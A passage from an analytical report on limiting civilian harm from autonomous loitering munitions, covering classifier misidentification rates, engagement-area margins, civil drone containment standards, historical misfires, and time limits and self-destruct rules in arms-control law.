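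Endurance matters for the same reason. *Cooperative Control Simulation Validation Using Applied Probability Theory* (Schulz, 2003) describes a loitering munition, then under development for the US Army, that would cruise for 45 minutes. With the same traffic, an average of 24.5 vehicles would be in the 1 km² area at some point during those 45 minutes, and the chance of a wrong trigger would be 39 per cent.

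All these percentages assume that the munition doesn't meet a tank first. It can dive only once, so if it attacks a tank, it can't hit any tractor it would have met later. Kish and colleagues have a formula for this case. If one tank is at a random spot in the 10 km² area and the classifier recognises it 9 times in 10 when the camera reaches it, the munition hits the tank 74 per cent of the time, hits a civilian vehicle 19 per cent of the time and finds nothing to attack 7 per cent of the time. The 33 per cent in the first row is the risk of hitting a civilian vehicle when the tank has already left.

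### How many triggers are genuine

With a misidentification rate of 2 per cent, 69 per cent of the munition's triggers in the 10 km² area are genuine. One tank, recognised with probability 0.9, produces 0.9 genuine triggers on average, and 20 civilian vehicles produce 0.4 wrong ones, so the genuine share is 0.9 / 1.3. This is well below 98 per cent because there are many more civilian vehicles than tanks. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect. How far anyone should trust a positive result depends on how common the thing is, as well as on the accuracy of the test.

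Kish and colleagues arrive at the same ratio when they scatter real and false targets at random over the battlefield. Their example has ten false targets for each real one, and the classifier finds about half of the real ones and mistakes about 1 in 100 of the false ones for real targets. The munition hits a real target in 83 per cent of its attacks.

The ratio can be much worse if the planner's information is poor. If there is only a 1 in 10 chance that a tank is in the 10 km² area, the average number of genuine triggers falls to 0.09 while the average for wrong ones stays at 0.4. The genuine share then drops to 18 per cent, even with the same classifier.

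A smaller area raises the genuine share only if the planner has information about where the tank is. If scouts have just seen the tank and the planner draws 1 km² around it, the share rises from 69 to 96 per cent. If the planner picks 1 km² at random from the original ten, the chance that the tank is inside falls tenfold, as does the number of civilian vehicles, so the share stays at 69 per cent. Wrong and right attacks then fall in the same proportion.

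### Areas with no civilians

If no civilian vehicles are in the area and none can enter, N is zero and so is w, so the classifier's error rate on civilian vehicles hardly matters. A mistaken dive on a boulder only wastes the munition. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that militaries could probably already use weapons that choose their own targets lawfully in some such settings. His examples are places without civilians, such as under the sea, and attacks on military vehicles, provided that tight limits in time and space apply.

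Friendly forces may still be in the area, and the classifier offers them little protection because it learned to recognise tanks on either side. If both armies drive similar models, the misidentification rate for friendly tanks could be close to 0.9 instead of 0.02. A single friendly tank with a 1 in 20 chance of straying into the area adds 0.045 to w, which is more than all the civilian vehicles add in the 1 km² example.

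Rare errors also add up over a campaign, even at a rate a policymaker might reasonably call safe. Scharre imagines a weapon that testers have shown to attack friendly forces only once in 10,000 encounters. The Defense Science Board, a US advisory body, counted the possible encounters between the Patriot air-defence system and friendly forces in the millions. At that scale, Scharre's weapon would attack its own side hundreds of times.

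### When the misidentification rate is wrong

A smaller area can substitute for a better classifier only if q stays the same when the area moves. Suppose q is 0.2 in this valley, which looks unlike the training images. The 1 km² area then gives w = 0.4 and a 33 per cent chance of a wrong trigger, the same as the original 10 km² area, while the planner still believes the chance is 4 per cent.

The risk can change even if the terrain does not, because the error rate can differ between types of vehicle. Jacques's fuller formula multiplies each type's density by its misidentification rate and adds up the products. Suppose the 20 vehicles in the 10 km² area are 18 cars, which the classifier mistakes for tanks 0.5 per cent of the time, and two tracked excavators, which it mistakes 15.5 per cent of the time. The average is still 2 per cent and w is still 0.4, but the two excavators account for more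 than three-quarters of w. At a construction site where ten of the 20 vehicles are excavators, w rises to 1.6 and the chance of a wrong trigger rises from 33 to 80 per cent, although the classifier, the area and the number of vehicles are the same. An average rate from a test set is useful only if the planner also knows the mix of vehicles.

A cautious planner could refuse to rely on q and set it to 1, which assumes that the munition dives on whatever it sees. This is the equivalent of the theorem by Wan and colleagues, whose guarantee holds for any component, however bad. Two vehicles in 1 km² then give an 86 per cent chance of a wrong attack. To bring that back to 4 per cent by shrinking the area alone, at the same density and with no arrivals, the planner would need 0.02 km², a square about 140 metres on a side, which is close to naming the target. The limits can make up for part of a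 classifier's uncertainty, but not all of it in ordinary traffic.

### Repeated looks at one vehicle

In the model, the classifier labels each vehicle once, but a circling munition may fly over the same parked tractor many times. If it dives the first time the classifier labels the tractor a tank, every pass adds another chance of error. Wan and colleagues calculate how quickly the chance of error grows for a checker that wrongly accepts 5 per cent of bad proposals. The chance of at least one wrong acceptance is 40 per cent after ten independent tries and 92 per cent after 50.

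Ten independent looks at each vehicle would raise the munition's chance of wrongly triggering on it from 2 to 18 per cent. In the 1 km² area, if no more vehicles arrived, the overall chance of a wrong trigger would rise from 4 to 31 per cent.

Errors on repeated looks are rarely independent, and the size of the effect depends on how closely they are related. If the tractor's outline misleads the classifier, ten looks from the same angle will all be wrong or all be right, so the chance of at least one error is the same as for a single look. If passing glare or a turn of the camera misleads it, the errors are nearly independent. If the relationship between errors is unknown, the safe assumption is that the chance of at least one error is the sum of the rates for each look, which for ten looks at 5 per cent is 50 per cent.

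Designers can reduce wrong-target attacks by requiring several looks to agree before the munition may dive. Two independent looks, each with a 5 per cent error rate, are both wrong only 1 time in 400. Agreement helps when the errors are independent, the same condition that made retrying dangerous. A second look adds nothing if an excavator looks like a tank from every side.

In the model, q is the chance that the munition will mistake a given vehicle for a target at any point during the window, under the actual rule for combining looks. A misidentification rate per image can't be used as q. A shorter window lowers q as well as the number of arrivals.

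### What caution costs

Every way of lowering w also loses some real targets. The threshold on the classifier's score is the simplest case. In an example from Kish and colleagues, a munition searches for one target among an average of 25 false ones. The setting that hits the target most often does so 53.5 per cent of the time and attacks something else 31.8 per cent of the time. If a commander caps the chance of a false attack at 20 per cent, the best remaining setting still hits the target 48.3 per cent of the time. The cap prevents more than a third of the wrong attacks and loses about a tenth of the hits on the target.

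Kish and colleagues also let the threshold change during the flight. With no cap on false attacks, the best schedule lowers the threshold steadily, because a munition that runs out of time has destroyed nothing. Near the end it attacks any object it meets, a tactic they call "go for broke". Capping the chance of a false attack flattens the schedule, and varying the threshold gains at most 3.4 per cent over keeping it fixed. So a designer who caps false attacks to protect civilians loses little by fixing the threshold before launch, and avoids a munition that attacks more readily as its deadline approaches.

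A smaller area is more likely to exclude the tank, because the tank's exact position is unknown. Suppose the error in its reported position follows a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 500 metres along each axis. The chance that the tank is within a distance r of the reported point is then 1 − e<sup>−r²/(2σ²)</sup>.

| Circle (km²) | Chance that the tank is inside (per cent) | Chance of a wrong trigger, q = 0.02 (per cent) |
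|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.8 | 33 |
| 3 | 85 | 11 |
| 1 | 47 | 4 |

Cutting the area from 10 to 3 km² removes two-thirds of the risk but misses 15 tanks in 100. Cutting it from 3 to 1 km² misses another 38. The best size depends on how accurate the tank's reported position is, and that accuracy falls every minute if the tank drives off after the scouts report it. At 20 kilometres an hour, the tank leaves the 1 km² circle in under two minutes. An army that wants both a small area and a decent chance of a hit needs fresh information, which a munition cannot receive after launch if its radio is jammed.

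### A hundred copies of one classifier

The figures so far describe one munition. A hundred munitions of one type would share the classifier's weaknesses and any flaw in the monitor. Suppose each has its own 1 km² area with two civilian vehicles, no arrivals and no tank, and q averages 0.02. That average can arise in two ways.

In the first case, each munition misclassifies 2 in every 100 vehicles at random, regardless of location. The army should expect about four wrong attacks, and the chance of more than ten is less than 1 in 300.

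In the second case, the classifier works perfectly in nine campaigns out of ten, but in the tenth something about the region makes it mistake 20 vehicles in 100 for tanks. The average error rate is still 2 in 100 and the expected number of wrong attacks is still three or four, but nine campaigns in ten have none and the tenth has about 33. A test programme that happened to use only the nine good regions would find no errors.

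Limits on each munition's area and time do not prevent the second pattern, because all 33 wrong attacks happen inside the permitted area and before the deadline. A separate limit on how many attacks can take place before somebody checks the results would reduce them. If the army launches ten munitions first, there is a 98 per cent chance in the bad region that at least one attacks a civilian vehicle. If anyone can see the wreck, the army holds back the other 90, and the expected number of wrong attacks falls from 33 to about three. This limit works even if nobody knows q in advance, but somebody must be able to tell a burnt tractor from a burnt tank.

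A cap also matters for a single weapon that carries several missiles. Kish (2005), in *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles*, covers vehicles with one warhead, several or an unlimited supply. He looks for settings that maximise hits on real targets while limiting the probability of at least a given number of false attacks. A commander can use this kind of constraint to set separate tolerances, for example a 10 per cent chance of at least one wrong attack but a 1 in 1,000 chance of at least three.

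Shared errors also make it less useful to have munitions check one another. Jacques simulated a rule under which two munitions had to agree before either attacked. When the false attack rate was high and the warhead weak, the rule raised mission success from 14 to 38 per cent. When false attacks were already rare and the warhead strong, the losses from missed targets slightly outweighed the benefit. These results assume that the two munitions err independently.

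He also shows why the errors would not be independent. In his example, three kinds of non-target make up 60, 10 and 30 per cent of the total, and the classifier mistakes them for targets 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the time, which averages 10 per cent. But an object that one munition has mistaken is more likely to be of a kind the classifier often mistakes, so a second munition will mistake it 14.5 per cent of the time. The chance that both are wrong is then 1.45 per cent, against 1 per cent if the errors were independent.

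This extra risk comes only from the mix of objects. Two identical classifiers viewing the same excavator from the same side could agree almost every time, whether right or wrong. Jacques suggests sending the second munition along a different path to view the object from another angle.

### Damage before anyone can step in

Since the misidentification rate may be wrong and may be wrong everywhere at once, it is useful to have a bound that does not contain it. Scharre proposes one, which he calls damage potential: the amount of damage a malfunctioning weapon could do before a human can correct it. He names five things that set it:

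- the hazard of the weapon itself, such as the size of its warhead and whether it attacks people or vehicles;
- the delay between the first failure and a person's correction;
- the speed at which it attacks;
- the amount of ammunition it carries;
- the distance it can cover.

He compares four weapons that could use the same radar-seeking sensor and software. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, can search for more than two and a half hours and dive on any radar it finds. A hypothetical drone that needs a person's permission before each shot can roam as widely as the Harpy, but its errors are about as limited as the HARM's. A second hypothetical drone, which doesn't need permission, could keep hitting wrong targets until it runs out of missiles.

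In the exposure model, a longer flight time alone can raise the chance of a wrong trigger from 8 per cent to 79 per cent. The lower figure is for the HARM's four and a half minutes and the higher for the Harpy's two and a half hours, both for a munition that targets vehicles, with the 1 km² area and traffic of the earlier example. Scharre's bound is the same for both flight times, because a weapon with one warhead can make only one wrong attack.

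The bound has to cover all weapons of the type in use at once. Scharre contrasts such a fleet with soldiers, who make many mistakes but seldom thousands of identical ones at the same moment. He also gives a reason to distrust low probability estimates. The physicist Richard Feynman, investigating the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. People in a military organisation could disagree as widely about q, but they can bound the damage without settling the disagreement.

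The estimate requires a realistic figure for the delay before operators learn of a wrong-target attack. If they launch a munition every two minutes and take half an hour to learn that one has hit a bus, another 15 will have left, in addition to those already circling. If jamming has cut the radio link, nobody can correct the munitions in the air, and only their time window will stop them. With a 30-minute window, errors could then go uncorrected for up to 30 minutes, and the number of possible attacks would depend on how many munitions were in the air.

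## Engagement areas

The calculations for the fictional munition assumed that it never leaves its engagement area. If it does, it may attack among people the planner never counted, so the planner needs separate evidence that the boundary will hold. Civil aviation authorities have described the evidence needed for ordinary drones. Accidents and stray flights show what happens when a boundary fails. In one accident, a missile hit the wrong ship well inside a closed area.

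### Four areas that look alike on a map

| Area | Whom or what it addresses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement area | The weapon | Forbids attacks outside the line |
| Safety range | People on the ground and at sea | Keeps them away from places where misses, debris or a faulty weapon could land |
| Kill box | Friendly aircraft and artillery | Lets them fire into the box without asking the commander who set it up each time |
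| Exclusion zone | Outsiders, such as merchant ships | Warns them to stay out or risk attack |

Of the engagement area, the kill box and the exclusion zone, only the engagement area constrains the weapon itself. US doctrine uses kill boxes to coordinate friendly forces, and crews who fire into one still have to identify their targets. An exclusion zone, such as the one Britain declared for 200 nautical miles around the Falkland Islands in 1982, works only if outsiders hear the warning and obey it, and it doesn't make everything inside a lawful target.

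People often use "kill box" and "engagement area" loosely. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the US think tank Center for a New American Security, describes weapons that search a set area for a class of target and notes that this area is often called a kill box. Because the paper is about what the weapon may search, its kill box is an engagement area.

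A limit on where a weapon may attack also differs from a limit on where it may go. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the record of an expert meeting, includes a speaker's example of a ground robot with strict limits on its target but complete freedom over its route, which could do damage by driving through a village on the way. The munition has to fly from its launch site to the stretch of road, so it needs a flight boundary that covers the whole route and an attack boundary around the road. Outside the attack boundary, it must be unable to dive on anything.

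### How large the areas have been

The United States developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) after the 1991 Gulf War to find mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles (about 160 km²) for anything that matched its library of targets. According to CNAS, it passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the area or the search time grew.

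The exposure model supports their worry. With two civilian vehicles per square kilometre, LOCAAS would have encountered about 320 of them in a full search. To keep the chance of a wrong trigger during that search at 4 per cent, it could have misidentified only about 1 in 8,000 of the vehicles it encountered.

By contrast, US forces used the CBU-105 in Iraq in 2003. A person picks a group of vehicles, and the aircrew know which group they are attacking. The bomb releases 40 small warheads over the group, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle. The bomb covers at most 1,500 by 500 feet (about 0.07 km²), less than a two-thousandth of the LOCAAS area.

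Sometimes the target's movement determines the size of the engagement area. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s flew to where a ship had been and searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. A ship moving at 30 knots can be 18.5 km away after 20 minutes, so the missile would have to search nearly 1,100 km². A slower missile or an older sighting makes the area larger, even when a smaller one would be safer.

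Loitering munitions let the operator choose the engagement area. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) repeats a description of the Israeli Harpy NG as circling for up to nine hours over an area that a person designates and attacking enemy radars there. Radars are easier to tell from civilian objects than tanks are, because few civilian devices transmit like an air-defence radar. The same area would carry far more risk if the munition used a classifier to find tanks.

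### Checking position against the line

The munition enforces its boundary by estimating its own position, calculating the distance to the nearest part of the boundary, and breaking off when that distance falls below a margin. The distance calculation is easy, and engineers can test it thoroughly. Most of the difficulty is in estimating the position and choosing the margin.

The margin has to cover several errors at once. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) groups the errors that affect a drone's position under the term total system error. In EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), this includes the accuracy of navigation, the drone's failure to follow its path exactly, errors in the map, and delays. A weapon also needs room to break off and has to allow for the reach of its warhead. With invented but plausible figures, the munition's margin might be:

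| Allowance | Distance (metres) |
|---|---|
| Navigation error | 20 |
| Error in following the path | 10 |
| Map error | 10 |
| Position half a second old, at 60 metres per second | 30 |
| Four seconds to break off, at 60 metres per second | 240 |
| Reach of fragments from the warhead | 100 |
| Total | 410 |

Adding the errors together is cautious because they are seldom all in the same direction. But most of the total comes from speed and the warhead, which better navigation would hardly change.

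If the operator promises that nothing will land outside a square of 1 km², the 410-metre margin must lie inside the boundary on every side. That leaves a square 180 metres across where the munition may attack, or about 3 per cent of the area. With the same margin, a 10 km² square keeps 55 per cent. If the operator instead puts the margin outside the boundary and lets the munition attack anywhere in the 1 km² square, the planner has to know who is in about 3.2 km². The gains from shrinking the area, which looked easy to get in the exposure model, therefore run out roughly when the area is no wider than twice the margin.

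A munition can also be inside the engagement area while the vehicle in its camera is outside it. From a height of 500 metres, a camera angled 45 degrees below the horizon points at ground 500 metres ahead, and one angled 20 degrees below points at ground almost 1,400 metres ahead. A veto based on the munition's position stops an attack on that vehicle only after the dive has begun. Designers can add a second check that predicts the point of impact and blocks the dive at the start if that point is outside the area.

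The second check is weakest when the camera points far ahead, because an error of one degree in its angle moves the predicted point by about 75 metres at 20 degrees, compared with 17 metres at 45 degrees. The vehicle may also move after the munition has passed the check. At 20 kilometres an hour it covers 56 metres during a ten-second dive, which could take it over the line.

### What civil regulators ask of a boundary

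Civil drones must also be kept inside a set area. *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), published by JARUS, a group of aviation authorities from many countries, sets out a method for judging the risk of a drone flight. It excludes drones that carry weapons, so its figures don't apply directly to munitions, but they do show how much evidence regulators want before they rely on a geographic boundary, even in peacetime.

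The method surrounds a flight with four areas:

- The flight geography is where the drone flies when everything is normal.
- The contingency volume is a strip around it. If the drone enters the strip, the crew must bring it back.
- The ground risk buffer is the ground beyond the strip. A drone that gets past the strip must come down here.
- The adjacent area is the land farther out, where a runaway drone might crash. It reaches as far as the drone can fly in three minutes at top speed, but never less than 5 km or more than 35 km.

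At 60 metres per second, the munition would have an adjacent area reaching 10.8 km from the line. Around a 1 km² square, that is about 400 km² of land. The operator has to estimate how many people live there, because the required strength of containment depends on it. For a drone as fast as the munition, with the least assurance that it will stay under control, weak containment is enough if the average is below 50 people per square kilometre, medium containment up to 500, and strong containment up to 5,000. Above that, the method doesn't allow the flight. JARUS also requires the operator to limit the size of crowds within 1 km.

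The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) spells out the three levels in the CAA's *COR*, its containment requirements.

| Level | Leaving the permitted volume | Leaving the ground buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Less than once in 1,000 flight hours, or no probable single failure may cause it | No separate requirement |
| Medium | The same as low | No single failure may cause it, and the CAA must accept the standard for any software that could |
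| High | Less than once in 10,000 flight hours, or no remote single failure may cause it | The same as medium |

Engineers expect a probable failure at least once in a drone's life. A remote failure is unlikely to happen to any one drone but will happen several times across all drones of its type. At every level, a drone that leaves the volume must immediately begin to end its flight. The buffer must normally be at least as wide as the drone's maximum height, although the CAA warns that this may be too little for fixed-wing aircraft, which can glide. A munition flying at 500 metres would therefore need a buffer of at least 500 metres, more than the 410 metres calculated earlier.

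In EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 Containment* (2022), the agency shows how a drone with a flight termination system, a cut-off that ends the flight, can meet the stronger requirements. Its example is a drone near the bottom of the SORA scale:

1. The operator loses control less than once in 100 flight hours.
2. Most of these failures end in a crash inside the volume, and the drone flies out less than once in 1,000 hours.
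3. The cut-off fails less than 1 time in 100.
4. The drone therefore leaves the buffer less than once in 100,000 flight hours (1/1,000 × 1/100).

Step 2 is an assumption. EASA considers it reasonable to treat an exit as at least ten times less likely than a crash inside, without analysing the particular drone. Step 3 rests partly on tests and partly on a simple, separate design. EASA asks for at least ten successful activations in a row on the bench, ten on the ground and twenty in flight. After ten successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and it takes about 300 to show that the rate is no higher than 1 per cent. EASA therefore adds a test with as many activations as the cut-off will go through in its lifetime. A munition flies once, so its cut-off might go through only a few activations, and a test of that length would prove very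 little.

The industry complains that the figures are too pessimistic. The SORA method assumes that a drone leaves its volume once in 1,000 flight hours and that the cut-off fails 1 time in 10, which gives one escape in 10,000 hours, as DroneXL's *DCRO* (2025) explains. DCRO, a Dutch drone association, argues that drones escape less often than this. According to its *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025), manufacturers and operators agree that the assumptions have no basis in real data. These groups have an interest in lighter rules, but the regulators' text also calls some of the figures assumptions.

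Even the pessimistic figure of one escape in 10,000 hours is small next to the classifier's errors. It means one escape in 20,000 half-hour flights. In the 1 km² area with two civilian vehicles and no arrivals, the munition had a 4 per cent chance of a wrong trigger, or about 800 in the same number of flights. If a weapon's boundary were as reliable as a civil drone's, nearly all the remaining risk would lie inside it. Whether it can be that reliable in a war depends mainly on navigation.

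### The boundary and the four conditions

A boundary breach is easy to detect because instruments can measure position. Under open sky, satellite navigation places a drone within a few metres. If the satellite signal disappears, the munition can fall back on inertial navigation, which estimates position by adding up measured accelerations and turns since the last known position. Nobody can jam it from outside, but its errors grow with time. In the 1 km² area, the margin left a permitted square only 180 metres across. If the error grew by one metre per second, that square would shrink to nothing in 90 seconds, and a careful design would then stop the munition from attacking.

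An engagement area can also be enforced independently of the classifier, because position normally comes from the navigation system rather than the camera. A munition that navigates by comparing its camera image with a stored map loses some of this independence, because smoke or snow could cause errors in both the classifier's label and the position estimate.

The boundary check must also be independent of the munition's guidance, which is harder to achieve. If both use the same satellite receiver and it reports a position 5 km from the true one, the munition flies to the wrong place and the check confirms that it is inside the area. Wan and colleagues' theorem includes this risk as Γ, the chance that the estimate of the situation is wrong.

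EASA requires that an automatic cut-off take its position from a different system than the one that steers the drone. It doesn't require a different technology, because it considers that disproportionate for a cut-off that only has to work 99 times in 100. Two satellite receivers from different makers satisfy the rule, but jamming can make both lose the signal at once, and the multiplication in step 4 then no longer holds. If interference misled both receivers in 1 flight in 100, the chance of an escape would be about 1 in 100, 200 times the civil figure for a half-hour flight. A weapon's boundary therefore needs at least one position source that fails for different reasons than satellite receivers do.

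A hundred munitions with the same receivers, launched into the same interference, could also all leave their engagement areas on the same afternoon. For displays with several drones flying at once, JARUS recommends looking for failures the drones have in common.

To rule out a bypass, engineers have to trace the wiring and software, as with any monitor, and control who can change the boundary. The boundary check enforces whatever the operator enters, so one wrong digit in the first decimal place of a latitude moves the area by at least 11 km. The software can catch some of these mistakes, for example by refusing an area that is beyond the munition's range or overlaps a town on its map.

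The fictional munition's fallback is to break off and head for an empty field, but it can't find the field if it doesn't know where it is. A position failure would therefore disable both the boundary check and the escape route. Civil cut-offs avoid this by ending the flight wherever the drone is, usually by stopping the motors. A munition could do the same after making its warhead safe, provided there was nobody below it could hurt. Because a falling drone could hurt people below, the civil rules count the people under the buffer as well as those under the flight path.

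### Weapons that left their area

On 4 October 2001, Ukrainian forces in Crimea fired air-defence missiles at target drones over the Black Sea during an exercise. One, a long-range S-200, flew past its target and destroyed Siberia Airlines flight 1812 from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk, killing all 78 people on board. The Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates air accidents in former Soviet states, concluded that the missile had brought the airliner down. Ukraine first denied this and later paid compensation to the families without accepting legal liability.

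The airliner was more than 200 km from the launch site, still within the missile's range. The drone's position determined where the attack was meant to happen, but nothing on the missile kept it in that area after it missed the drone. A boundary check on the missile's own position, with an independent way to end the flight, guards against this kind of failure without having to recognise an airliner.

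Drones have also crossed into countries that were not at war. In August 2025 one crashed in a field in southern Estonia. Estonia's Internal Security Service thought it was probably a Ukrainian drone sent against targets in Russia, and that Russian interference with satellite navigation had diverted it. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland. The Polish government called the incursion deliberate, while the Belarusian military said jamming had pushed drones off course.

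If Russia sent the drones into Poland on purpose, no boundary failed, since the operators chose the route. If jamming diverted them, they show how far off course a bad position estimate can take a weapon. The Estonian case is better evidence of this danger, because Ukraine had no reason to attack Estonia. Neither case shows how often drones stray. Most long-range attack drones fly to coordinates entered before launch and don't search for targets, so these incidents are evidence about navigation, not classifiers.

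### The wrong object inside the area

In December 1988 a US Navy jet fired an unarmed Harpoon anti-ship missile at a hulk in the Pacific Missile Range, north-west of Kauai, Hawaii. The missile's guidance locked on to an Indian merchant ship, the Jagvivek, and the missile hit its superstructure, killing a crewman. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Missile Kills Merchant Ship’s Crewman*, the Navy had issued a notice to mariners closing several thousand square miles of ocean to merchant ships, and the accident happened inside that area.

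The missile stayed where the Navy had planned, so a perfect boundary check would not have stopped it. According to another Los Angeles Times (1988) report, the Navy said the jet had fired close enough to the merchant ship's path for the missile to guide on that ship instead of the hulk. The jet fired from beyond visual range of both ships.

The Navy and the ship's captain disagreed about why the ship was there. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), the captain said he was following a course the Navy had given him and had heard 40 minutes before impact that he was clear of the danger area. The Navy could not confirm this. A merchant ship at 15 knots covers 18.5 km in 40 minutes, so even an accurate message could have been out of date by the time the missile arrived.

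The closed area at Kauai was a safety range, and it was only as effective as the warnings to ships. If the seeker will attack any ship it finds, one ship in several thousand square miles is enough for an accidental strike. In the exposure model, the misidentification rate is then close to 1, and no practical reduction in area compensates for that when the ship is already near the missile's path.

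Some weapons have avoided the problem by being placed where civilians can't go. CNAS describes CAPTOR, a US mine that sat on the deep ocean floor from 1979 and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. There were no civilian objects at that depth, the mine didn't respond to surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. The safety came from the location and from telling friendly crews about it, and the boundary around the minefield added little.

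Another method is to redraw the area as people move. C-RAM, a gun system that defends military bases against rockets and mortar shells, receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft. Its computer uses them to calculate engagement zones, and the system fires only inside those zones. At the 2016 meeting, a speaker told the ICRC that nobody had reported harm to bystanders from the system in 11 years. The commander can also switch it off at any moment, so the zones alone don't explain that record. The method depends on air traffic controllers knowing where nearly every airliner is, and nobody tracks ground vehicles such as tractors that way.

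For civil drones, the European version of SORA gives the lowest risk rating to flights over a controlled ground area, where only people taking part in the flight are present, and makes the operator fully responsible for keeping it that way. Elsewhere it relies on population maps, which EASA warns may come from census data. Because a census records where people live, such a map can show a factory or a market as empty when hundreds of people are there at midday.

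A planner who clears the 1 km² area and its buffer, and blocks the road, can be confident about where the munition's effects will fall and who will be there. Without these steps, an assured boundary guarantees only that the effects will fall within the line and its margin. The safety of a farmer who drives a tractor across that line then depends on the classifier, the time window and the abort rules.

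## Time windows and self-destruction

A time window limits how many vehicles a munition encounters, which lowers the chance of a wrong trigger. It also keeps the attack close to when a commander last knew what was in the engagement area. If the window closes at noon, a farmer who drives into the area at half past twelve is safe, provided the munition is harmless by then.

### Loiter time, old information and disposal

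Suppose scouts look at the stretch of road at 11:00 and report a tank and no civilians. The operator launches at 11:20, the munition arrives at 11:30, and it may attack until noon. Discussions of time limits often mix up three periods in this story:

- Loiter time is how long the munition searches over the area. Here it is 30 minutes.
- Time since last observation is the age of the commander's information. It is already 30 minutes when the munition arrives and 60 minutes at noon.
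- Time to harmlessness is how long it takes before a munition that has found nothing can no longer hurt anyone. It ends soon after noon if the munition disposes of itself properly. If it doesn't, the period can last for years.

A time window that starts when the weapon arrives limits only how long it can loiter. An operator could set a half-hour window based on a report from the day before. To limit the age of the information, the window has to start when someone last observed the area.

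How quickly the scouts' information goes out of date depends on the place. If civilians arrive at random at an average rate of r per minute, the chance that none has arrived t minutes after the scouts looked is e<sup>−rt</sup>. The table gives this chance as a percentage.

| Minutes since the last look | One arrival every 2 hours | One every 20 minutes | One every 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96 | 78 | 8 |
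| 30 | 78 | 22 | Under 0.1 |
| 60 | 61 | 5 | Under 0.1 |

On a quiet farm track, an observation that no civilians are present is still true half an hour later about four times in five. On a road where a civilian arrives every 20 minutes, it is usually false before the munition gets there. Cutting the loiter time from 30 minutes to 10 helps less than one might expect, because the information is already 30 minutes old when the loiter begins and 40 minutes old when it ends.

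The tank's crew may also surrender, friendly troops may advance into the area, or a ceasefire may begin. A munition still searching an hour later could carry out an attack that its commander would no longer approve.

### The legal record

Governments have used time limits for more than a century to contain weapons that cannot tell one target from another. A naval contact mine explodes when a ship touches it, whoever owns the ship. Article 1 of the Hague Convention of 1907 on such mines, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, has three rules:

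- Drifting contact mines must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them loses control of them.
- Anchored contact mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings.
- Torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed their mark.

Only the rule for drifting mines sets a numerical time limit, which starts when a person loses control of the mine. Applied to the munition, the same rule would start the time limit when jamming cut the radio link. The rule for anchored mines works like an engagement area, since it takes effect when the weapon leaves its position.

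The convention applies only if every country in a war has joined it. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on its history, it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, and it covers only contact mines, not modern mines that sense a ship without touching it. The article nevertheless concludes that the convention influenced customary law, the rules that bind countries through their general practice.

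The convention also gave no way to judge whether a mine was reliable enough. The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), which covers mines on land, introduced numerical standards. It distinguishes self-destruction, in which an automatic mechanism destroys the mine, from self-deactivation, in which the mine stops working because a part it needs, such as a battery, has permanently run out.

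The protocol's Technical Annex sets two limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 activated mines still works as a mine after 120 days. If self-destruction fails for 1 mine in 10, the back-up can fail in at most 1 in 100 of the remaining mines (1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000). A battery makes a good back-up because it runs down without any mechanism having to work.

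Both thresholds count only activated mines, so a mine that lands and never arms itself is outside them, although it still contains explosive.

Under the protocol, soldiers who lay anti-personnel mines by hand must either fence, mark and guard the minefield and clear it before they leave, or use mines that meet the two thresholds. A time limit can therefore substitute for keeping civilians out. The rule for scattered anti-tank mines is looser, requiring an effective self-destruct or neutralising mechanism only "to the extent feasible", with no figure. The United Nations lists 106 parties to the protocol, which has been in force since December 1998. Many countries soon decided that a time limit was not enough for anti-personnel mines, and the Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans them whether or not they self-destruct.

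The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions. It exempts munitions that have all five characteristics listed in its definition. This exception was written with sensor-fuzed weapons in mind, in which each submunition searches for its own target.

| Requirement | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions in each munition | The number of wrong attacks and of unexploded warheads that one munition can cause |
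| Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg | Small, easily overlooked duds, and fuzes squeezed into too little space |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | Explosions wherever a submunition happens to fall |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | The time for which a submunition that finds no target stays dangerous |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | The same, if self-destruction fails |

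The list specifies no failure rate. Its requirements also cover only what the submunition is designed to do, so one that misclassifies a tractor as a tank and hits it still meets the third requirement.

The CBU-105 fails the first requirement because it has 40 warheads, carried in ten canisters of four (Human Rights Watch, 2016). It would also fail if the canisters were counted instead of the warheads, because the requirement is fewer than ten.

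None of these texts governs the fictional munition, which is neither a mine nor a cluster munition, but they are useful precedents. Most rely on the weapon's own mechanism to end the danger.

### Claimed and observed failure rates

Investigators have checked such mechanisms after three conflicts.

| Weapon and place | Claimed failure rate | Observed failure rate | How investigators counted |
|---|---|---|---|
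| US self-destructing mines, Kuwait, 1991 | 0.01 per cent | At least 1.7 per cent | Duds that a contractor found in one of seven sectors, divided by all the mines the US reported using |
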